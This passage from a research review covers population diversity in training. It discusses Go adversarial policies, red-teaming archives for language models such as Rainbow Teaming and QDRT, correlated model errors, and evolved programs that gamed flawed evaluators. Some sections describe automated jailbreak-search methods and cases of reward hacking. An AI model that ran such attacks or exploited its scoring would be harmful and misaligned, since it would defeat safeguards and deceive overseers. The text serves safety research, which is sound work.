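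Teiletche and colleagues addressed this objection by keeping the training budget and the pool size of eight cooking partners fixed, and changing only how many of the eight were distinct. With one or two distinct partners, every cooperator scored close to zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the worst test partner rose to as much as 39. The average score over all test partners stopped improving after four distinct partners. Because the partners all came from the same source, the number of distinct behaviours probably caused the improvement.

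PopGen may still have had an advantage because the test partners resembled its own. The test partners were short hand-written programs with simple roles, such as only loading the pot, and PopGen's partners are also short programs whose roles can be described in a sentence. The language models never saw the test roles, but those roles were fairly ordinary. Teiletche and colleagues note that a larger population is more likely to include a partner similar to any given new one, and that only a study with people would show whether the method helps people.

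### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

Jha and colleagues tested their agents with people. In training, they varied the kitchen rather than the partner. Their program takes the walls of one of five standard *Overcooked* kitchens and places the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random, which gives about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. A single policy then cooks with a copy of itself in one new kitchen after another. They call this cross-environment cooperation (CEC).

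Training in many kitchens helps an agent work with new partners, even though it only ever trains with itself. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent trained in one kitchen can memorise a sequence of movements, such as going to the third square from the left. That sequence is useless in a new kitchen, so the agent has to learn the task itself, along with general habits that suit many partners, such as staying out of the other cook's way.

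Every method trained for three billion steps and was tested in the five standard kitchens. CEC had not trained in any of these kitchens, while FCP and the other methods had trained a separate agent for each. CEC still scored highest on average when agents worked with others trained by the same method from different starts.

In 100 new kitchens from the generator, FCP scored zero, as did E3T, which adds randomness to the partner's actions during self-play. This result is less impressive because each of those agents had trained in only one kitchen, and the test varied exactly what CEC's training had varied.

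The result in the standard kitchens could also reflect a shared convention. If all the CEC agents learned to circle clockwise, for example, they would work well together and still fail with anyone else. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained by different methods. They used the scores to simulate a population that gradually switches to whichever method does best, and the population moved towards CEC or a version of CEC with some extra training in the test kitchen.

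The results of the human study are more mixed. Eighty people each cooked with several agents in one of two standard kitchens. CEC scored significantly higher than FCP, but E3T scored higher than CEC. People nevertheless rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents, and it bumped into them least. The choice between E3T and CEC could therefore depend on whether the score or the human partner's experience matters more.

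E3T had trained in the test kitchens and CEC had not, so the human scores don't show which kind of variety is better. The experiment also didn't test varied partners in varied kitchens. It does show that varying the partners need not come first, which fits the success of a single driving policy in a varied simulator. If an environment generator already exists, it is worth trying before training a population of partners.

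### Opponents that look for weaknesses

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to make an agent fail, which a new partner isn't trying to do, though it may be unhelpful. The agent was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They froze KataGo's weights and rewarded an attacking agent only for beating it. The attacker could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but could not read its weights.

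The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs beat the attacker easily. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger in time.

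The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacker, which makes a cycle at the top level of play. There were good reasons to expect self-play to prevent this, since idealised self-play converges to an equilibrium and Czarnecki and colleagues expected few cycles among strong players.

KataGo's problem resembles that of the wrestlers that all charge. If neither copy of KataGo detects that a ring is in danger, neither will play to capture it or learn to protect it.

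Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to a small share of its training games. The team trained a defender against a succession of attackers for nine rounds, and built another Go program with a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each finished system.

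| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attackers | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The two results for the nine-round defence come from different attackers. One won 81% of games using less than 5% of the defender's training computation, but won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. The other won 42% using 26% of the defender's training computation. More search also helped the December 2023 network. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that the attacker's win rate against that network fell to 27% when the network searched 65,536 positions. The defences therefore made attacks harder but did not make the systems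 safe from them.

In the nine-round defence, the defender faced nine attackers from a single lineage. Each began as a copy of the previous one, and all of them attacked rings. The defender learned to beat every earlier attacker and still lost to a new variation. Because the attackers were so similar, its failure is little evidence against training with varied opponents. KataGo's developer made a similar point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, noting that the attack on the new kind of network and one of the attacks on the nine-round defender were still attacks on rings.

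The Go results show that repeated practice against one kind of attack isn't enough to make a system robust, but they leave open how well practice against a truly varied set of attackers would work. Tseng and colleagues suggest population methods such as policy-space response oracles but did not test them. One obstacle is the computation required, since over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

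Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested the idea in two much simpler environments. They suspected that earlier defences had failed because the defender met too few kinds of opponent, so they trained a defender against a population of opponents. They then tested it against newly trained attackers, which is the appropriate test. These attackers needed more training steps to exploit it, and larger populations gave more protection. But the defender could still be exploited, and larger populations mean more opponents to train.

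Training with varied opponents may also help language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes self-play between an attacker and defenders in prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The defenders' resistance on separate tests rose almost steadily during training. Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it but did worse against others, and training against several defenders at once produced more diverse attacks. These results are encouraging for variety among attackers, but the Go defenders also did well against the attacks they had practised on. A further test is to train a new attacker against the finished model and report how much computation it needs to beat it.

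### When sharing data makes agents worse

Training a varied group can also make its members weaker. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, studied groups of ten agents that explore separately and pool their experience. Each agent plays a tenth of the episodes and learns from all of them. In principle, this gives every agent more varied experience of the task without requiring more episodes.

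Lin and colleagues compared these agents with one agent trained alone on the same amount of data, with a network of the same size. A typical member of the group scored lower than the lone agent on most of 55 Atari games and three of four simulated robots, an effect the researchers call the curse of diversity.

The cause seems to be that nine-tenths of each agent's experience comes from other agents. An agent that strides learns little about striding from the falls of one that hops. It may also overrate a movement it never tries, and only its own attempts would correct the mistake.

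To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on identical data. In each pair, one agent played 90% of the episodes and the other played 10%. The agent that played less did much worse. The gap was about as large as the one between a lone agent and a member of a group of ten, and the two gaps were correlated across the Atari games.

Letting the ten agents vote on each action, or averaging their actions, often made up for the loss, so the problem may not show up in studies that report only the group's joint score. It matters most to someone who trains a group in order to pick one agent from it.

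The simple fixes only partly worked. Storing more past experience helped two of the simulated robots but did little on most of the Atari games tested. Using fewer agents, or having them share parts of their networks, improved individual agents but made them more alike, so voting helped less.

Lin and colleagues propose cross-ensemble representation learning (CERL). Each agent keeps its own network, which also learns to predict how much reward each of the other agents would go on to earn. These extra predictions are used only to help the network learn features that make the others' experience more useful, not to choose actions. On a simulated humanoid, CERL cut the gap between a lone agent and a group member from about 3,000 points to about 500. It also gave the best joint scores on both the Atari games and the robots, and it increased the Atari networks' parameter count by at most 5%.

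These experiments measured scores under the training conditions, so they show that diversity can lower those scores, but not whether it would help the group cope with a change. The reduction also depends on sharing data. Agents in a PBT population that learn only from their own episodes avoid it, whereas PGA-MAP-Elites, which trains one critic on every agent's experience, might not. An engineer who pools data can check for the reduction by training one agent alone on the same number of steps. CERL is harder to use with very large models because it needs a separate network for each agent. For such models, Lin and colleagues suggest sharing part of the network and using another method, such as an explicit reward for diversity, to keep the agents different.

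## Whether diversity widens the coverage of alignment-relevant behaviour

A varied group of agents that scores no better than a single agent may still be worth training if it reveals more harmful behaviours. People deciding whether a model is safe to use need to know if it will give dangerous advice, deceive users or cheat on its tests. The claim is that diverse search or training reveals more of these behaviours, or keeps more of them available for study, than a search for the highest score does.

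There is fairly good evidence that testers find more kinds of failure in a finished model when they vary the prompts they give it. Engineers can also vary the models themselves during training, hoping that different models will fail in different ways. There is much less evidence that this works, and an extra problem is that all the models usually learn from the same reward.

### Archives of attacks

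Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. An automated search for the most effective attack tends to return many versions of one trick. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by storing attacks in a MAP-Elites archive. The main experiment used 100 cells, one for each combination of ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, such as role play or deliberate misspelling.

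1. **Choose.** The algorithm draws a stored prompt at random and picks a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak.
2. **Rewrite.** A language model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell's category and style. The algorithm discards the result if its wording is too close to the original.
3. **Test.** The target model answers the new prompt.
4. **Compare.** A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that got the more harmful answer takes the cell.

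After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts got harmful answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. Two simpler versions did worse, one that ignored the stored prompts and one that rewrote each prompt only within its own cell. The second version's worse result implies that attacks from one cell were useful starting points for another.

Rainbow Teaming also found more kinds of failure than PAIR, which has a language model revise each attack repeatedly. On a list of 100 specific harmful requests, Rainbow Teaming got the target to comply with 41, compared with 11 for PAIR using the same rewriting model. But those counts come from one classifier, and a different classifier gave only 7 for Rainbow Teaming and 1 for PAIR.

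A full archive can also be less varied than it seems. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the check on wording, the success rate rose to 99%, but near-copies of the same prompts filled many cells. In a separate test on cyberattacks, an automated judge counted every prompt in the archives for four target models as a success, while human experts accepted 80% to 94%.

Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives of attack prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, with little change in the model's general abilities. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. The Go programs similarly beat the attacks they had practised on and lost to new ones. Samvelyan and colleagues compared the retrained model only with the original,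 so their experiment doesn't show whether training on 1,200 less varied attacks would have worked as well.

### Successors and what they count

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained four attacking models instead of evolving prompts directly. Each model specialised in certain attack styles and was rewarded only if its prompt succeeded in the requested style and category. Their method, QDRT, filled 96% to 98% of 154 cells on three target models, while Rainbow Teaming filled 40% to 66%.

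Part of that gap comes from the starting prompts. Rainbow Teaming began with weak prompts from public datasets, whereas QDRT's attackers first trained on a set that PAIR had improved. An earlier method for training attackers is the fairer comparison because it also used the improved set, and it filled 74% to 80%.

Wang and colleagues then had an independent model relabel the attack styles, and QDRT stayed ahead. But they kept the original harm scores, which came from the classifier that had rewarded the attackers in training, so some attacks may have received high scores without producing a harmful answer.

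A search's coverage can be no guide at all to how much harm it finds. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sorted prompts into 625 cells by how indirectly they made a request and how much authority they claimed. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 1, and a cell counted as harmful if its score was above 0.5. Each search used 15,000 queries.

| Target model | Cells filled | Harmful cells | Highest score | QD-score |
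|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.0% | 370 | 1.00 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3% | 146 | 1.00 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72.3% | 0 | 0.50 | 213.2 |

GPT-5-Mini has the highest coverage and a higher QD-score than GPT-OSS-20B, yet the search found no harmful cells for it. A filled cell here means only that the search tried a prompt of that kind, so the number of harmful cells is the more useful figure to check first in such a map.

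PAIR filled 63.2% of the cells for GPT-OSS-20B, far more than the archive method, but found only half as many harmful cells. This supports the archive method, but the comparison needs checking because the results table lists 173 harmful cells for another baseline whose 7.2% coverage amounts to only 45 filled cells.

### Toxicity search with species

These archives need someone to choose the categories in advance. Shelar (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, written with Travis Desell, instead groups prompts into species during the search. The distance between two prompts is

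d = 0.7 × difference in meaning + 0.3 × difference in the answers' moderation scores

and a prompt joins the nearest species if it is within 0.25 of that species' most successful member. Google's Perspective API, an automated moderation service, scores each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1.

Over five runs against Llama 3.1 8B, the search reached a maximum toxicity of 0.73 with species and 0.47 without them. The prompts also covered more topics with species. The toxicity gain was confined to the extremes, as the 95th percentile was about 0.3 either way.

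A larger follow-up didn't confirm the higher peak. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) compared the search with species, the search without them and RainbowPlus, an archive method based on Rainbow Teaming. They ran each method seven times, scoring about 1,000 answers per run. The search with species had the lowest median peak toxicity, though the differences in peak toxicity were not significant. Over the course of a run, the most toxic answer it had found so far was significantly less toxic than that of either alternative.

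The results on diversity depend on the measure. Among each run's 50 most toxic prompts, RainbowPlus had the widest spread of meanings, while the search with species had more clusters of similar prompts than RainbowPlus. More clusters don't necessarily mean more kinds of failure, because a cluster needs at least three prompts that are close together, and 50 unrelated prompts would form none. The search with species did not differ significantly from the same search without species on either measure.

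Shelar and Desell also ran the search across several processes. With four, the median running time fell from 12.8 hours to 4.0 and the search ended with more species, but it didn't reliably find more toxic answers. Neither study retrained the target model, so there is no evidence yet on whether training on what this kind of search finds makes a model safer.

### What a filled archive leaves out

Coverage always depends on the chosen descriptors. Shelar and Desell grouped the same 100 starting prompts, with the same target model, using different weights for meaning and moderation scores in the distance formula. With all the weight on meaning, the prompts formed no species large enough to count. They formed seven species with 30% of the weight on moderation scores, ten with 40%, and five with 50%. Wang and colleagues leave a systematic test of QDRT with other categories to future work.

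When the descriptors don't distinguish two failures, both fall in the same cell and the stronger one can hide the other. Archives also miss failures that the test cannot elicit. Munshi and colleagues used single messages and text replies, which cannot reveal what a model does late in a long conversation or with access to someone's files. *T-MAP* (2026) extends the approach to agents that use tools, with 64 cells that each combine one of eight risks with one of eight styles, such as data leakage through role play. It can find failures that the earlier archives could not record, but it still depends on which risks and styles someone chose to list.

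An empty cell usually means no prompt landed there. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) filled only 36 of its 216 cells, using 30 prompts over 30 generations. That is about four attempts per cell if spread evenly, so the other 180 cells are mostly untested.

A filled cell with no harmful answer is also weak evidence of safety. The 15,000 queries in *Manifold of Failure* average 24 per cell. If one prompt in 100 of a given kind would cause a failure, 24 random attempts would find no failure 79% of the time. A guided search should do better, but nobody can calculate how much better without knowing where the failures are. A tester can therefore report that a search of a certain size found no failures of certain kinds, but not that the model has none.

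### Comparing separately trained models

Varying the models could help expose faults, because separate lineages may fail differently and testers can compare them. For example, a tester wouldn't need to know the right answers to see that two of the 100 BERT models disagreed on sentences with subject and object swapped.

Suppose two models each misbehave on 10% of inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. When one fails, the chance that the other behaves properly is

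(1 − 0.1) × (1 − ρ)

If the models' failures are independent, comparing the models exposes 90% of them. If the failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, it exposes 36%, and if the models always fail together, it exposes none.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Even unrelated models would agree somewhat more than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

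This also affects an overseer who uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

Using several developers' models doesn't solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Surprising events probably account for some of this correlation, since they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper reports that correlations between people's errors are typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

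*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.60 to 0.83, depending on the calculation method. Averaging 15 models would reduce the bias by a factor of 3.9 if their errors were independent, but it barely reduced the bias in three of four comparisons. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, which differs from Kim and colleagues' result.

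Lineages in one training population have even more in common than these models, including their reward and often their starting weights. Their failures are probably at least as correlated, although the BERT runs show that large differences are possible. The studies above measured factual errors and forecasts, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often separate lineages learn to deceive or cheat in the same way.

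### One flawed score in every cell

Failures are especially likely to coincide when they raise the score. Suppose an archive holds programs that plan delivery routes, sorted by length and by method. Shorter routes score higher, but the evaluator doesn't check that a route visits every address, so a program can raise its score by skipping nine addresses in ten.

| Cell | Best honest score | Best cheating score | Stored program |
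|---|---|---|---|
| Short program, adds one stop at a time | 70 | 96 | Cheats |
| Short program, improves a complete route | 75 | 97 | Cheats |
| Long program, adds one stop at a time | 80 | 98 | Cheats |
| Long program, improves a complete route | 85 | 99 | Cheats |

The archive is full, and its four programs differ in length and method. Its QD-score is 390, compared with 310 for the honest programs they replaced. Every measure has improved or stayed the same, but none of the stored programs performs the task.

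MAP-Elites can even help the flaw spread. A program that cheats by skipping addresses may produce offspring that differ in length or method but still skip addresses, and each one beats the non-cheating program in its new cell. Separate niches don't prevent this because the same evaluator scores all of them.

Diversity would help if skipping addresses worked in only some cells. If only long programs could do it, short programs would still visit every address, and the jump from 75 to 98 might prompt someone to investigate. Sorting programs by the share of addresses they visit would also keep programs that visit every address in the archive. But an engineer who thinks of measuring this share could add it directly to the evaluator.

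Something very similar happened in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, where programs had to choose which parts of a text a language model should keep in memory. The evaluator didn't check that the programs kept the permitted amount, and evolution produced one that exploited this. After adding the check, the researchers had to repair both of their evolved programs. A later run produced another invalid program at iteration 1,264, which broke a rule that the software didn't enforce. The researchers discarded it and reported a program from iteration 1,073, which the search had not kept.

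*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes evolved code that was supposed to balance work among a model's parts, known as experts, but scored well by giving 97% of them zero weight. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that such exploits were common in AlphaEvolve experiments, even after a separate agent had checked each set-up for known loopholes. In one case, a program created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant.

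These cases show that training with islands and archives still needs a sound evaluator. They aren't evidence that populations exploit loopholes in rewards more than single models do, since such loopholes appear in ordinary reinforcement learning as well as in evolutionary search. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions.

An independent check can limit the spread of programs that exploit the scoring. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reads every program that passes the evaluation and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs it flags as exploits can't become parents. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends letting the language model edit only part of a program, because rewriting whole files led to more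 frequent and subtler exploits.

### The closest direct test

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a reward that was easy to exploit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer briefly, rewarding it only for matching the length of a short correct answer. With a weak KL penalty or none, the model trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without a KL penalty, and Qiu and colleagues saw no exploits.

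They suggest this is because evolution strategies score 30 slightly altered copies of the model and move its weights in the direction that works well on average. A trick that works only with one precise set of weights would lose its advantage when noise changes them. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the averaging wouldn't stop a trick that survives small changes, such as skipping addresses.

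The experiment also provides little evidence about preserving diversity. The 30 copies exist for only one step before the algorithm combines their results into a single model, so there is only one lineage. A stronger KL penalty also prevented the exploit in GRPO, without a population.

No published experiment appears to compare how often a diverse population and a single model exploit the same flawed reward when trained on it with equal computation. The population-based language-model studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly report accuracy. To test this, researchers could plant a known flaw in the reward, measure true performance separately, and count how many lineages exploit the flaw. They could also check whether an overseer who compares the lineages notices the flaw sooner than one who examines a single model.

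### Harmful behaviours that an archive keeps

Preserving diversity can also keep behaviour that ordinary selection would have removed. Suppose one assistant earns 40 points by flattering users while honest ones earn 90. PBT would soon overwrite the flatterer. In MAP-Elites, it keeps its cell and can become a parent until a higher-scoring assistant with the same descriptors appears.

An overseer can study a stored model that flatters and use it to test whether a detector works. The model is a liability if the archive supplies models for use or examples for further training. Replay methods such as EliteReplay preserve useful alternatives, including different readings of an ambiguous question, but they would also preserve a harmful strategy if the program that checks answers accepted it. An engineer can keep such examples for study while barring them from becoming parents or training data.

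Archives of attacks need similar care because the attacks work on more than one model. In *Rainbow Teaming*, prompts evolved against one model were on average about half as successful against others. Shelar and Desell left their prompt collections out of the code they released because this kind of research can help attackers as well as defenders.
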